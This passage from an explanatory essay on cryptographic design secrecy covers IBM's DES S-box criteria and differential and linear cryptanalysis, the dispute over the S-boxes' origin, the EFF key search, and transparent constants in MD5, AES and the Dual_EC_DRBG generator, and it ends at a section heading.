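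| S-4 | Inputs that differ in one bit give outputs that differ in at least two |
| S-5 | Inputs that differ in exactly the two middle bits give outputs that differ in at least two |
| S-6 | Inputs that differ in both of the first two bits and agree in the last two give different outputs |
| S-7 | For any non-zero input difference, at most 8 of the 32 pairs give the same output difference |
| S-8 | The arrangement of the S-boxes minimises the chance that three active neighbours all give zero output difference |
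| P-1 | Two of each S-box's output bits go to middle positions in the next round, and two go to shared positions |
| P-2 | The four output bits of an S-box reach six different S-boxes, and no two reach the same one |
| P-3 | If one S-box sends a bit to the middle of another, the second sends none to the middle of the first |

The three P criteria govern the shuffle after the S-boxes. According to Coppersmith, IBM's other criteria concerned only ease of implementation.

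By 1990 outsiders knew part of this list. Biham and Shamir could name S-4, S-5 and S-6 as design rules, but not S-7 or S-8, the two criteria that refer most directly to the attack.

### How the criteria bring in more S-boxes

Coppersmith's argument for the criteria goes through the number of S-boxes that are active in a single round.

Suppose only one S-box is active. The input bits it shares with its inactive neighbours must agree, so only its two middle input bits can differ. Because the first and last input bits are unchanged, S-3 ensures that the two outputs differ. They differ in at least two bits, by S-4 if one middle bit differs and by S-5 if both do.

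Since Δf = Δm₀ ⊕ Δm₂, every differing output bit must also appear in the data entering the S-boxes in the round before or the round after, where it activates an S-box. P-2 ensures that two such bits activate two different S-boxes. The attacker would still want a pattern with one active S-box in every round, in which one differing bit cancels the previous difference and the other passes to the next round. P-3 rules this out, because the pattern would need two S-boxes to send bits to each other's middle positions.

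Suppose two neighbouring S-boxes are active and the attacker wants both to have zero output difference. The left S-box has an inactive neighbour on its left, so its first two input bits are unchanged. S-3 requires different outputs when the first and last input bits are both unchanged, so the left S-box's last bit must differ if its outputs are to be equal. Similarly, the right S-box has an inactive neighbour on its right, so its last two input bits are unchanged and its first bit must differ. Its second bit must also differ because it is the same as the left S-box's last bit. The right S-box's input difference therefore begins with 11 and ends with 00, and S-6 requires different outputs for such a difference. At least one output bit must differ, which activates an S-box in an adjacent round.

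With three neighbouring S-boxes, the attacker can succeed. The same steps show that the three input differences must have the forms 00··11, 11··10 and 10··00, where each dot is a middle bit that the attacker may choose. All three S-boxes can then produce zero output difference, which leaves the next round with no active S-boxes. This pattern averages 1.5 active S-boxes per round. By Coppersmith's count, every other pattern averages at least 1.6.

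Because of S-7, each active S-box multiplies a pattern's probability by at most 8/32, or one quarter. A pattern with n active S-boxes therefore has a probability of at most about (1/4)^n. At 1.6 active S-boxes per round, sixteen rounds contain 25.6, and the bound is about 1 in 2.6 × 10^15.

### The best pattern the attacker has left

If IBM had stopped at S-7, the pattern with three neighbours could have succeeded with probability (8/32)^3, or 1 in 64, every two rounds. S-8 told the designers to try to do better. They looked at all eight places where three neighbours can sit, took the attacker's best choice of middle bits in each, and arranged the S-boxes to make the worst case as small as possible. The worst case that remained uses the first three S-boxes:

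| S-box | Input difference | Pairs with equal outputs |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 000011 | 7 of 32 |
| S2 | 110010 | 4 of 32 |
| S3 | 101100 | 5 of 32 |

Anyone can check the first line against the table of S1 printed earlier. The difference 000011 pairs each entry in row 0 with an entry one column away in row 1, and does the same for rows 2 and 3. Row 0, column 4 and row 1, column 5 both contain a 2. Rows 0 and 1 have four more such matches, and rows 2 and 3 have two, for a total of seven.

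Treating the three S-boxes as independent, the probability that all of them return equal outputs is

7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 140/32,768 = 35/8192 ≈ 0.00427,

or about 1 in 234. Because the S-boxes share input bits they are not quite independent, and the true figure varies with the key.

The attacker can repeat this pattern for as long as they like. They start with two messages that agree in the half about to enter the S-boxes and differ in five bits of the other half. The first round adds no difference, because its S-boxes receive identical data. The halves then swap, and the five differing bits enter S1, S2 and S3. With probability 1 in 234 the outputs are equal, so this round adds no difference either. After the next swap the two messages are back in their starting position. Six such steps succeed with probability

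(35/8192)^6 ≈ 1 in 1.6 × 10^14, or 2^−47.2.

### From the pattern to the full cipher

Biham and Shamir's first attack needed seven of these steps to reach the end of the sixteen rounds. It would have taken about 2^58 encryptions, more than the 2^56 needed to try every key. Their *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES* (1993) removed one step by placing the pattern in rounds 2 to 14.

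Round 1 now comes before the pattern, and the attacker doesn't know which difference it will produce. Only S1, S2 and S3 are active in that round, so the difference can affect only 12 bits and has 4,096 possible values. The attacker prepares a batch of 8,192 messages that covers all of them. The batch contains about 16.8 million candidate pairs, and in exactly 4,096 of these, the chosen difference cancels the one round 1 produces. The attacker doesn't know in advance which pairs these are, but can sort them out afterwards.

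At the other end, the attacker does not need to predict rounds 15 and 16. If the pattern held, five of the S-boxes in round 15 are inactive, so 20 specific bits of the two encrypted messages must agree. Sorting the batch by these bits leaves about sixteen pairs, and further checks leave slightly more than one. The attacker derives a few complete keys from each surviving pair and tests them directly. This replaces the earlier version's voting, which needed an enormous amount of memory.

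Biham and Shamir brought the total to about 2^47 chosen messages by running two equally likely patterns together. This total agrees with the probability of the six steps, and Coppersmith gives it more exactly as 2^47.2. Courtois (2005) later found that 2^47 is right if the key changes often during the attack, but that the attack needs about 2^48.34 messages on average against one typical fixed key.

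In theory the attack takes less work than an exhaustive search, but Coppersmith argued that the comparison is misleading. Attackers can run an exhaustive search on their own machines, but for this attack they must get the machine that holds the secret key to encrypt more than 10^15 bytes of their choosing. At a million blocks a second, that would take about five years. He concluded that the attack was infeasible in practice, and used the amount of text it requires as a measure of IBM's success.

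The measure is correct only if no better pattern exists. Biham and Shamir used a search program to look for one and believed they had found the best, but they had no proof.

### What happens when the S-boxes change

Coppersmith was describing his own work and admitted to strong opinions about DES. Biham and Shamir provide better evidence because they were trying to break the cipher and began without IBM's explanation. They altered DES in various ways and worked out how many chosen messages the attack would need against each version. The 1990 figures below count both messages in each pair.

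| Change to DES | Messages needed, 1990 attack | Messages needed, 1993 attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2^58 | 2^47 |
| Same eight S-boxes in another order | 2^46 | 2^38 |
| One entry changed in one S-box | 2^38 | 2^33 |
| Every entry random | 2^21 | 2^21 |
| Every row a random ordering of 0 to 15 | 2^44 to 2^48 | 2^44 to 2^48 |
| S-boxes with evenly spread differences | not given | 2^26 |
| No shuffle after the S-boxes | not given | 2^19 |

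Most of these figures were calculated from the probabilities of patterns, because an attack with 2^38 messages was too large to test. Biham and Shamir ran the attack on shortened versions of DES and broke the eight-round version in under two minutes on a personal computer.

The reordered cipher isolates the effect of S-8 by using IBM's own tables with S1, S7 and S4 side by side. The best pattern then has a probability of 7/32 × 8/32 × 8/32, or about 1 in 73, compared with 1 in 234 for the published order. Over six steps, this makes the attack hundreds of times easier, although the individual tables are unchanged. A critic in 1976 who examined the S-boxes one by one could not have seen this effect.

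Changing a single number does more damage. If the third entry in the top row of S1 becomes 14 instead of 13, the inputs 000000 and 000100 both give 14. They differ only in a middle bit, so the attacker needs one active S-box instead of three every two rounds. Only one of the 32 pairs with this difference gives equal outputs, but a 1 in 32 chance is still about seven times better for the attacker than 1 in 234. The change breaks S-3, which forbids repeating a number within a row.

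Entirely random tables have many such repeats. Biham and Shamir calculated that 97 per cent of random sets of eight S-boxes allow a pattern with a probability of at least 1 in 8 every two rounds. The attack then needs about two million messages, or 17 megabytes of text. If IBM had chosen every entry at random, as David Kahn suggested at the 1976 workshop, anyone who discovered differential cryptanalysis could have broken the cipher.

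Biham and Shamir probably carried over their 1993 figure for random rows, tables that obey S-3 but ignore the other criteria, from 1990. The figure is unchanged, although the improved attack needs about 2,000 times fewer messages for DES and 256 times fewer for the reordered cipher. It is also close to the 1993 figure for DES itself, so if it were correct, S-3 would account for most of DES's resistance to the attack. If the improvement also saved a factor of 256 for random rows, the range would be 2^36 to 2^40 messages, and attacking IBM's S-boxes would require over a hundred times as many messages as attacking most random tables of this form.

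Even experts who knew about the attack could make the S-boxes worse. After the first results appeared, several researchers proposed S-boxes in which every output difference is equally common, so that the attacker could not exploit a more likely one. But a difference of zero would then be as common as any other, so two inputs that differ only in the middle bits would give the same output one time in sixteen. This again lets the attacker use a single active S-box. IBM's tables are less even overall, but they never give the same output for two inputs that differ only in the middle bits.

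These results are strong evidence that the secret choices strengthened DES against differential cryptanalysis, though no outsider could have tested this in 1976.

### The criterion IBM did not use

In *Linear Cryptanalysis Method for DES Cipher*, Matsui (1994) attacked the same S-boxes in a different way. Linear cryptanalysis examines messages one at a time and looks for combinations of input and output bits that agree more or less often than they would by chance.

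The most lopsided example in DES is in the fifth S-box, S5, between the second of its six input bits and the exclusive-or of all four output bits. The two agree for only 12 of the 64 inputs, compared with 32 in an ideal table, so an attacker who assumes they differ is right 81 per cent of the time.

In a version of DES with three rounds, Matsui applies this relation to the first and third rounds. Each gives an approximate equation between some data bits and one key bit. The data bits in the middle of the cipher are unknown, but they appear in both equations and cancel when the attacker combines them. What remains connects bits of the message and its encrypted form, both of which the attacker has, to the exclusive-or of two key bits. The combined equation is true if both approximations are true or both are false, which has the probability

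(12/64)^2 + (52/64)^2 ≈ 0.70.

The attacker evaluates the known side for many messages and takes the more common answer.

Longer versions need more approximations. If n independent ones hold with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, their combination holds with probability

1/2 + 2^(n−1) × (p₁ − 1/2) × (p₂ − 1/2) × … × (pₙ − 1/2).

Each extra approximation brings the result closer to an even chance, and the number of messages needed grows with the inverse square of the remaining bias. For five rounds the probability is 0.519, and 2,800 messages are enough to determine the answer with 97.7 per cent confidence. For all sixteen rounds the bias is about 1 in 3.5 million, and Matsui estimated that the attack needs 2^47 messages. The attack recovers 14 key bits, and the attacker finds the other 42 by trying every combination.

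The first version of Matsui's linear cryptanalysis needs about as many messages as differential cryptanalysis, but the attacker only has to know what the messages say, not choose them. In 1994 Matsui used an improved version to recover a DES key in fifty days with twelve computers. Producing the encrypted messages took forty of those days.

IBM's criterion S-2 gives only partial protection because it applies to output bits one at a time. Matsui's relation in S5 combines all four output bits, so S-2 does not restrict it, and it holds for only 12 of the 64 inputs. One of his relations for a single output bit, in S1, holds for 22, which is much closer to half. Coppersmith proposed a stronger criterion, S-2′, under which no combination of output bits may be close to a combination of input bits. As far as he could remember, it had not been part of the design. He thought S-2 had helped DES resist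 the new attack and S-2′ would have helped more.

Researchers found other gaps. In *An Improvement of Davies' Attack on DES*, Biham and Biryukov described a third attack faster than exhaustive search. It exploits the bits that neighbouring S-boxes share, and they suggested further criteria that would have blocked it. These gaps suggest that IBM's team prepared for the attack it knew and did not anticipate the others. They make it less likely that the designers had a complete theory of how to break ciphers, but they are little evidence of what NSA knew.

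### The reason for the silence

Coppersmith writes that IBM kept the design considerations secret after discussions with NSA, because publishing them would have revealed differential cryptanalysis and weakened the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography. On his account, the secret considerations made the cipher stronger, although the public suspected IBM of hiding a weakness.

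The criteria make this reason credible. To check S-7, a reader has to sort pairs of inputs by their difference and count how often each output difference occurs, which is how the attack begins. S-8 describes the attacker's best pattern. By contrast, S-4 and S-5 look like general advice to mix the bits well, and NSA confirmed both in 1977, but not S-7. The reason also fits Walter Tuchman's 1976 statement that IBM had used classified design principles without meaning to, since NSA would have had to know the attack already to classify the defences against it.

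The secret was also valuable to NSA because the technique worked against several other systems. Biham and Shamir used it to break FEAL-8, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT, with about 128 chosen messages. They broke a version of Snefru, a function that Xerox offered for producing short fingerprints of files, in three minutes on a personal computer. For eight rounds of Lucifer, IBM's own earlier cipher, they needed only 24 pairs of messages. Secrecy put everyone who relied on such systems at risk, because the designers did not know which attack to guard against.

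When Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES that his team had known of, he refused to say.

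## After 1994: what outsiders could check and what they still had to trust

When Coppersmith explained the S-boxes in 1994, the tables had been public for nineteen years and the attack they resist had been public for four. Comparing his explanation with both confirms some of his claims, but readers still have to take his word for the others.

### What the tables confirm

Coppersmith's simplest claim is that DES meets the criteria. A short program can check whether the S-boxes meet each of S-3 to S-7. For S-8, a reader can try the eight S-boxes in all 8! = 40,320 orders and see whether any order does better than the published one.

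Whether a table meets S-2 has no definite answer, because the criterion doesn't say how close to an exclusive-or of input bits is "too close". De Meyer and Vaudenay measured how far each table departs from the ideal of 32 matches in 64 inputs. For single output bits, the largest departure is 10 in S4 but 18 in S7, so whether S7 passes could depend on how strictly the reader interprets S-2.

The claim that the criteria hinder differential cryptanalysis is better supported, because Biham and Shamir had already attacked altered versions of DES and found most of them much weaker. The tables have not changed since 1975, and chance is unlikely to have produced tables and an ordering that resist the attack this well. Someone who shaped them must therefore have understood the attack, or something very like it, by then. Coppersmith writes that the IBM team did, and called it the "T attack". Outsiders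 can't confirm from the tables that IBM understood it, because the tables would look the same if NSA had supplied the rules.

### What rests on Coppersmith's word

Coppersmith also states that his list contains "the only cryptographically relevant criteria". No test can show that such a list is complete. Outsiders can only look in the tables for regularities that the listed criteria don't explain, which an unlisted criterion might have caused.

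In *What do DES S-boxes Say to Each Other?* (2003), Courtois, Castagnos and Goubin looked for properties that involve two or more S-boxes at once. The published criteria suggest that IBM chose the S-boxes independently, so a strong link between them would need another explanation. Courtois and colleagues reported some unusual properties but later revised their claims and added a note that the properties were much less exceptional than they had looked.

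It is easy to misread a pattern in the DES S-boxes, because eight tables of 64 entries contain so many possible patterns that some will look improbable just by chance. To judge a pattern, an analyst needs to know how often it appears in other S-boxes that meet the same criteria, and for a long time researchers had few such S-boxes to compare.

Coppersmith refused to say whether his team knew a stronger attack, which left outsiders with another question that later research has partly answered. Linear cryptanalysis and the improved version of Davies' attack need so many encrypted messages that they would make poor trap doors. A useful trap door would require a far better attack that researchers have not found in decades of public study. A trap door is therefore unlikely, but still possible.

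### Making new S-boxes from the published criteria

Even a complete list of criteria would not explain why IBM chose these eight tables over others that also qualify. De Meyer and Vaudenay's work gives an idea of how many others there are. They wrote a program that produces new S-boxes, and had to devise their own procedure because Coppersmith had published requirements but not a way to generate the tables.

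They also had to put numbers on the vague parts. For S-2, they limited the departure from 32 matches to 13. They added a limit of 14 for combinations of several output bits, to protect against linear cryptanalysis, and a rule that makes the output differences within each row less predictable. The program then works as follows:

1. List every row that meets IBM's requirements for a single row, and keep the 1,069,056 that also meet the stricter limits.
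2. Pick rows at random and look for two that can serve together as rows 0 and 2, or as rows 1 and 3. About one pair in 2,000 is suitable.
3. Join two such pairs into a complete table. About one combination in 1,260 fits.
4. Test the table against S-2, S-7 and the new linear limit. About one in 3,400 passes.

Starting from 10,000 suitable pairs, the program finds about ten S-boxes in 65 seconds on an ordinary computer. Finally, it puts eight of them in the best order under S-8.

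The criteria are hard to satisfy together without a method like this. De Meyer and Vaudenay point out that two sets of S-boxes proposed by other researchers in the 1990s each broke one of IBM's criteria. In one set, changing the last bit of the input 001000 changes the output from 1011 to 1001, which differ in only one bit, but S-4 requires at least two. In the other, nine pairs of inputs share an output difference, but S-7 allows at most eight.

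De Meyer and Vaudenay's own set compares well with IBM's:

| Measure | DES | New set |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the best difference pattern over 13 rounds | 2^−47.2 | 2^−53.0 |
| Most pairs in one S-box with the same output difference, out of 32 | 8 | 8 |
| Largest departure from 32 matches, one output bit | 18 | 12 |
| Largest departure from 32 matches, any output bits | 20 | 14 |

By the first measure, a differential attack on the new set would need about 54 times as many messages. A linear attack would also need about 54 times as many, because the best linear approximation over 15 rounds is weaker. These figures cover only two attacks, and De Meyer and Vaudenay suggest adding criteria against others.

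The higher scores do not show that IBM weakened its tables on purpose, because a team that had never heard of linear cryptanalysis would have left the same weakness as a team that wanted the attack to work.

The program also does not reproduce IBM's search, since its filters would reject all eight original S-boxes. Only S6 meets the new linear limit, but it has a row that breaks the new rule for rows.

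De Meyer and Vaudenay estimate that about 2^33, or 9 billion, S-boxes satisfy their rules, counting those that differ only in row order as one. IBM's looser rules admit more. If a secret attack worked on one in a million of the S-boxes that satisfy IBM's rules, a designer could choose from at least about 9,000 weak ones that pass every published test.

The program gives outsiders S-boxes to compare with the originals. It can produce about 350 in four minutes by reusing its list of rows. An analyst could relax the program's limits to match IBM's, generate a large sample, and check whether the DES tables stand out. For example, if IBM picked the tables that needed the smallest circuits, the DES tables should need smaller circuits than most of the sample.

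### Who made the S-boxes?

De Meyer and Vaudenay mention a legend that IBM left the design of the S-boxes to NSA. Several people with inside knowledge have since given conflicting accounts of what happened.

Schneier quotes two members of IBM's team, Walter Tuchman and Alan Konheim. Hughes (2004) gives a longer version of Tuchman's account in *IBM's original S-Boxes for DES?*, a message to a cryptography mailing list about an interview with Tuchman. Johnson (1998) covered DES in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, a classified history written for NSA. The copy that NSA released in 2007 blacks out the sentences about the S-boxes, but a later NSA release restores them. Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* reports on a 2011 talk by Dickie George, who had served on one of NSA's evaluation teams in the 1970s.

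| Witness | How the S-boxes came about |
|---|---|
| Coppersmith | IBM designed them, and NSA "provided technical advice" |
| Tuchman, quoted by Schneier | IBM developed DES entirely by itself, and NSA "did not dictate a single wire" |
| Tuchman, reported by Hughes | An IBM computer printed candidates over a weekend, and chip designers picked the ones that needed the smallest chip. NSA had no hand in the selection once the requirements were set |
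| Konheim, quoted by Schneier | IBM sent the S-boxes to Washington, and "they came back and were all different". They passed IBM's tests |
| Johnson, in the release by NSA | NSA worked closely with IBM to strengthen them |
| George, reported by Route Fifty | "We had to change the S-boxes" to withstand practical attacks |

Most of these accounts are compatible if NSA influenced the requirements and IBM then searched for tables that met them. Tuchman's denial, as Hughes reports it, covers only what happened after the requirements were set. This explanation also fits the Senate committee's finding that NSA had helped indirectly and IBM's statement to the Senate Intelligence Committee that NSA's testing had produced sensitive information. George's remark fits too if he meant that NSA found fault with IBM's first tables and IBM replaced them.

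Konheim's account is harder to reconcile, because he describes tables coming back from Washington, not advice. He may have been remembering an earlier design. According to the congressional Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), NSA reviewed IBM's earlier ciphers during the patenting process to decide whether to classify them. But nothing in the quotation indicates that he meant one of those ciphers, and Schneier reports it second-hand.

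If Konheim was describing the final tables, Coppersmith's list is much less valuable, because it could be a complete and honest account of IBM's criteria and still omit the ones NSA used. IBM's tests would have shown only that the new tables met the requirements IBM knew about.

The witnesses also differ on smaller points. Hughes says the search took a weekend, but *Applied Cryptography* cites a remark by Tuchman that the programs ran for months. Both could be true if the weekend was the last of several runs. George said that NSA decided early not to submit a cipher, while Johnson writes that it began working on one after the first submissions were disappointing. NSA could have started a design and then dropped it.

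None of the accounts is reliable enough to settle the matter. Hughes was repeating a conversation about events thirty years earlier. Johnson had access to NSA's files, but he dates the adoption of DES to July 1977, six months too late. George spent a year going through old documents and found that the notes of NSA's teams did not always agree.

Hughes was replying to someone who had asked for a copy of IBM's original S-boxes. If those tables differed from the published ones, outsiders could run the known attacks on both sets and see whether the change made DES stronger. None of the witnesses provides the original tables.

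### The weakness that everyone could see

While people argued over the S-boxes, the key was becoming too short. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) entered its DES-cracking machine in a public contest to be the first to find the key to an encrypted message. RSA Laboratories, the research arm of a security company, ran the contest. The machine found the key in 56 hours, testing more than 88 billion keys a second. It had cost less than $250,000 and taken under a year to build.

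The method was the exhaustive search that Diffie and Hellman had described in the 1970s. According to Rambus' *DES Key Search*, the machine had over 37,000 search units working in parallel. Each gave its keys a quick test, and an ordinary PC checked the keys that passed against stricter criteria. In 56 hours the machine got through

88 × 10^9 × 56 × 3,600 ≈ 1.8 × 10^16 keys,

or about a quarter of all the keys. A complete search would have taken nine and a half days. The machine was about eleven times slower than the one Diffie and Hellman had proposed, but cost an eightieth as much. Six months later, as EFF's *Cracking DES* records, the same machine and nearly 100,000 PCs found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

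The brute-force attack on DES needed no knowledge of how IBM had chosen the S-boxes, and better S-boxes would not have stopped it. The key length had been public since 1975. Even if IBM had published every criterion and the full record of its search for S-boxes that year, DES would still have become insecure once chips were cheap enough to try every key.

But NSA's reasons for wanting a short key were not public. According to NSA's fuller release of Johnson's history, the agency was divided over whether to help with the standard. Foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists might use a good cipher, but NSA had also found that the Soviet Union was intercepting the telephone calls of the US government and defence companies on a large scale. After deciding to help, NSA debated whether a cipher could resist everything except a massive and expensive key search. It then tried to persuade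 IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56.

That bargaining affected how long an exhaustive search would take. EFF's machine could have tried every 48-bit key in 53 minutes, but it would have needed more than six and a half years to try every 64-bit key. Sources disagree about where the bargaining began. *Applied Cryptography* gives the key in IBM's original submission as 112 bits, which would have put the search far out of reach.

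Johnson's account also conflicts with George's statement that NSA saw no need to change anything except the S-boxes. If Johnson is right, the critics of the 1970s had good reason to distrust NSA's motives, although they were probably wrong to suspect the S-boxes. The short key was not a backdoor, because its length was public and anyone with enough money could exploit it. But users who heard that 56 bits were enough did not know that NSA, which advised on the length, had wanted to keep an expensive attack possible.

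### Was the secrecy worth it?

Coppersmith gives an advantage over other countries as the reason for secrecy. That advantage was probably real, but its value depends on which foreign messages NSA could read because of differential cryptanalysis, and outsiders cannot find that out.

Keeping the design criteria secret did little for the people who used DES. The cipher resists differential cryptanalysis even when the attacker knows the technique, so NBS could have published the criteria without exposing a bank's messages. The bank could then have checked the S-boxes against the criteria, and NBS would have avoided much of the suspicion.

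NSA's advantage was also temporary. Coppersmith notes that Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas against a short version of FEAL in 1988, and that Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, shortly before Biham and Shamir's papers. Public researchers had caught up after about sixteen years. They caught up faster with RSA, an encryption method that needs no shared secret key. Johnson writes that government cryptologists had discovered the idea about five years before Ronald Rivest published it in 1977, and still regarded it as secret when he did.

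George said NSA had benefited greatly from outsiders' work on DES. Outsiders could do that work because NBS had published the whole cipher, and they might have done it faster if they had also known what the designers knew.

In 1975, IBM could have deposited a sealed copy of its criteria with a court or an archive, to be opened once the attack became public. Readers in 1994 would then have known that nobody had edited the list to match Biham and Shamir's results. IBM could still have left a criterion out of the sealed copy, but it would have had to do so before it knew what outsiders would discover.

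A similar conflict between secrecy and verification arose in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that researchers testing unreleased AI models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies consulted the US government on what to disclose, and withheld the names of the algorithms, the methods used and the exact dates of the discoveries. IBM had kept quiet about an attack that its cipher could resist, but these weaknesses are in systems that people now depend on, so silence would have left users exposed. The companies said there was no immediate threat, urged everyone to move to newer standards based on different mathematics, and brought their own move forward to the first half of 2027. Outsiders can act on that warning but can't use the statement to judge how serious the weaknesses are. In July, by contrast, Anthropic's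 *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two attacks in detail, neither of which affected a system in use. One was a full attack on a weaker version of HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that such an attack is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. If the December attacks are practical, the companies could prove it without publishing code by solving challenges that outsiders set, as EFF did in 1998, but accepting a challenge would reveal which algorithm is weak.

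## The 1990s to 2015: constants with a visible origin, and how they can be rigged

People had distrusted DES for years because it contained unexplained numbers, and from the early 1990s many designers took their constants from sources any reader would recognise. Cryptographers call such a constant a nothing-up-my-sleeve number, after magicians who show an empty sleeve before a trick.

### Sines, pi and roots

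A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. A good one makes it infeasible to find a file that matches a given hash. MD5, a hash function that Ronald Rivest published in 1992, uses 64 constants of 32 bits each. The constant for step i is the whole-number part of

2^32 × |sin(i)|,

with i in radians. The sine of 1 is 0.84147…, so the first constant is 3,614,090,360, and anyone with a good calculator can check the other 63.

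Schneier's cipher Blowfish (1993) fills its starting tables with 1,042 32-bit numbers taken from the binary digits of pi after the point. NSA also adopted this practice for its hash function SHA-256, part of the SHA-2 family, which starts from the fractional parts of the square roots of the first eight primes and takes 64 more constants from the cube roots of the first 64 primes.

Almost any numbers without an obvious pattern would work as MD5's constants. The advantage of sines is that Rivest could not choose their digits, only which function to use and how to turn its values into constants. A designer who used the digits of pi from the ten-millionth onwards would have lost that advantage, because they could have tried ten million starting points.

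A clean origin for the constants also doesn't show that the rest of the design is secure. In 2004 researchers found a way to produce two files with the same MD5 hash by exploiting how the algorithm's steps interact.

### A table built from a formula

Digits of pi suit a constant whose exact value hardly matters, but the values in a small S-box matter a great deal, as Biham and Shamir showed when they replaced those in DES with random ones. Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen designed the cipher that NIST adopted in 2001 as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the successor to DES. They instead built its only S-box from a published formula and explained each part.

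The AES S-box replaces one byte, or eight bits, with another. It uses a kind of arithmetic in which multiplying two bytes gives another byte, and every byte except zero has an inverse, the byte that multiplies with it to give 1. The formula has two steps:

1. Replace the byte with its inverse, leaving zero as it is.
2. Make each output bit the exclusive-or of five particular bits of the result, then flip four of the eight output bits.

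For example, the inverse of 01010011 is 11001010, and the second step turns this into 11101101. A short program can produce all 256 entries.

Daemen and Rijmen chose the inverse because mathematicians had already shown that it resists both differential and linear cryptanalysis. For any input difference, at most 2 of the 128 input pairs (1 in 64) produce the same output difference, compared with IBM's limit of 1 in 4 for DES. The second step complicates the simple algebra of the first, and the flipped bits ensure that no byte maps to itself or to its bitwise complement.

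Daemen and Rijmen still had some choices to make, such as which of 30 possible polynomials to use for the arithmetic. They took the first in a textbook's list. They acknowledged that other S-boxes would meet their criteria, and suggested that anyone who suspected a trap door could use a different S-box. Critics also had a new worry, that an attacker might exploit the formula's tidy structure, but nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher. AES users can regenerate the table and test the reasons for it, neither of which DES users could do in 1977.

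### Two unexplained points

NIST's next disputed standard, Dual_EC_DRBG (2006), had far fewer unexplained numbers than DES. It is a pseudorandom number generator, which stretches a small amount of true randomness into a long stream of numbers that should be impossible to predict. Computers use some of these numbers as secret keys and send others openly, so nobody should be able to work out the secret ones from the public ones.

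The generator uses an elliptic curve, the set of points (x, y) that satisfy

y² = x³ + ax + b,

where all calculations are modulo a large prime, meaning that only the remainder after division by that prime counts. A rule for adding points gives another point on the curve, and nP stands for the point P added to itself n times. Computing nP is quick even if n has 77 digits. On a well-chosen curve, nobody has published a feasible way to work backwards from P and nP to n.

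The standard fixes two points, P and Q. The generator keeps a secret number s, its state. Writing x(A) for the first coordinate of a point A, each step does the following:

- compute r = x(sP);
- output x(rQ), without its first 16 bits;
- replace s with x(rP).

Now suppose someone knows a number e for which P = eQ. If they can reconstruct the point rQ from the output, they can multiply it by e:

e(rQ) = r(eQ) = rP.

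The first coordinate of rP is the generator's next state, which determines everything it will produce from then on.

A small example uses the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, with Q = (5, 1) and P = 3Q = (10, 6), so e = 3. If r is 10, the generator computes 10Q = (7, 11) and outputs 7. Its next state is the first coordinate of 10P = (13, 10), which is 13. An attacker who sees the 7 finds the two points on the curve that begin with 7, namely (7, 6) and (7, 11). Multiplying them by 3 gives (13, 7) and (13, 10). Both begin with 13, so the attacker has the state and can calculate that the next output will be 9.

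In the real generator the attacker must also guess the 16 missing bits. *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, conference slides from August 2007 by Shumow and Ferguson of Microsoft, explains how. The attacker tries all 65,536 possibilities, about half of which correspond to points on the curve. Each of these points gives one candidate for the next state, and the attacker discards the candidates that don't match the following output. Shumow and Ferguson could not test this on the standard's own Q because they did not know e, so they substituted a Q they had made themselves. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output identified the state. By simple counting, a wrong candidate should sometimes survive as well, but a few more bytes would eliminate it.

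Making such a Q is easy. P is the curve's standard starting point, so a designer can pick a secret number d, publish Q = dP and calculate e from d. A multiplier e exists for every pair of points on these curves, so outsiders knew that the generator had a master key, but not whether anyone held it. Shumow and Ferguson said explicitly that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor.

Critics of DES had no answer when they were told to say what was wrong with the S-boxes. This time outsiders could say exactly which number would break the generator, but NIST kept the generator in its standard for seven more years.

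### Warnings, and the answer in 2013

People involved in the standard had asked about Q long before. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces an exchange from October 2004 in which John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop that summer, where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence "the public key for some random private key", and that private key is what an attacker needs. Johnson added that Q could have come from an open recipe, but that NSA had rejected the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

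By January 2005 two employees of Certicom, a cryptography company, had found the same attack, and Ferguson reported it to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) that year. According to Kelsey, NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". The final standard let users supply their own points if they could show that they had generated them at random, though NIST gave no such evidence for the original points. Products could get government certification only if they used the original points.

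Honest users had no obvious reason to choose the generator. It was thousands of times slower than its rivals, and the cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen had shown before NIST adopted it that its output was measurably biased. In *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* (Wired, November 2007), Schneier advised readers not to use it. NIST replied to him that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers. This was a weak reason to keep the points, because only someone who held the numbers could supply such evidence. NIST could have removed the doubt by replacing Q with a point generated by a published method.

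Most cryptographers assumed that nobody would use the generator. On 5 September 2013, newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The New York Times wrote that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen were more surprised by NIST's records, which listed dozens of commercial software libraries that offered the generator. It was the default in BSAFE, a widely used library from the company RSA Security. In December 2013, Reuters reported that NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made it the default. RSA denied knowingly agreeing to include a flawed generator.

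In September 2013, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) notes that RSA gave its customers the same advice on September 19. NIST removed the generator from its draft guidance in April 2014 and from the final standard in June 2015. Michael Wertheimer, NSA's director of research, called the agency's failure to drop its support earlier "regrettable".

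Nobody has published e for the standard's points, so there is no mathematical proof that NSA had it. The evidence against NSA is the leaked memos, its refusal to let Johnson discuss an open recipe, and the money that Reuters reported. This is much stronger than anything the critics of DES had.

### What NIST changed

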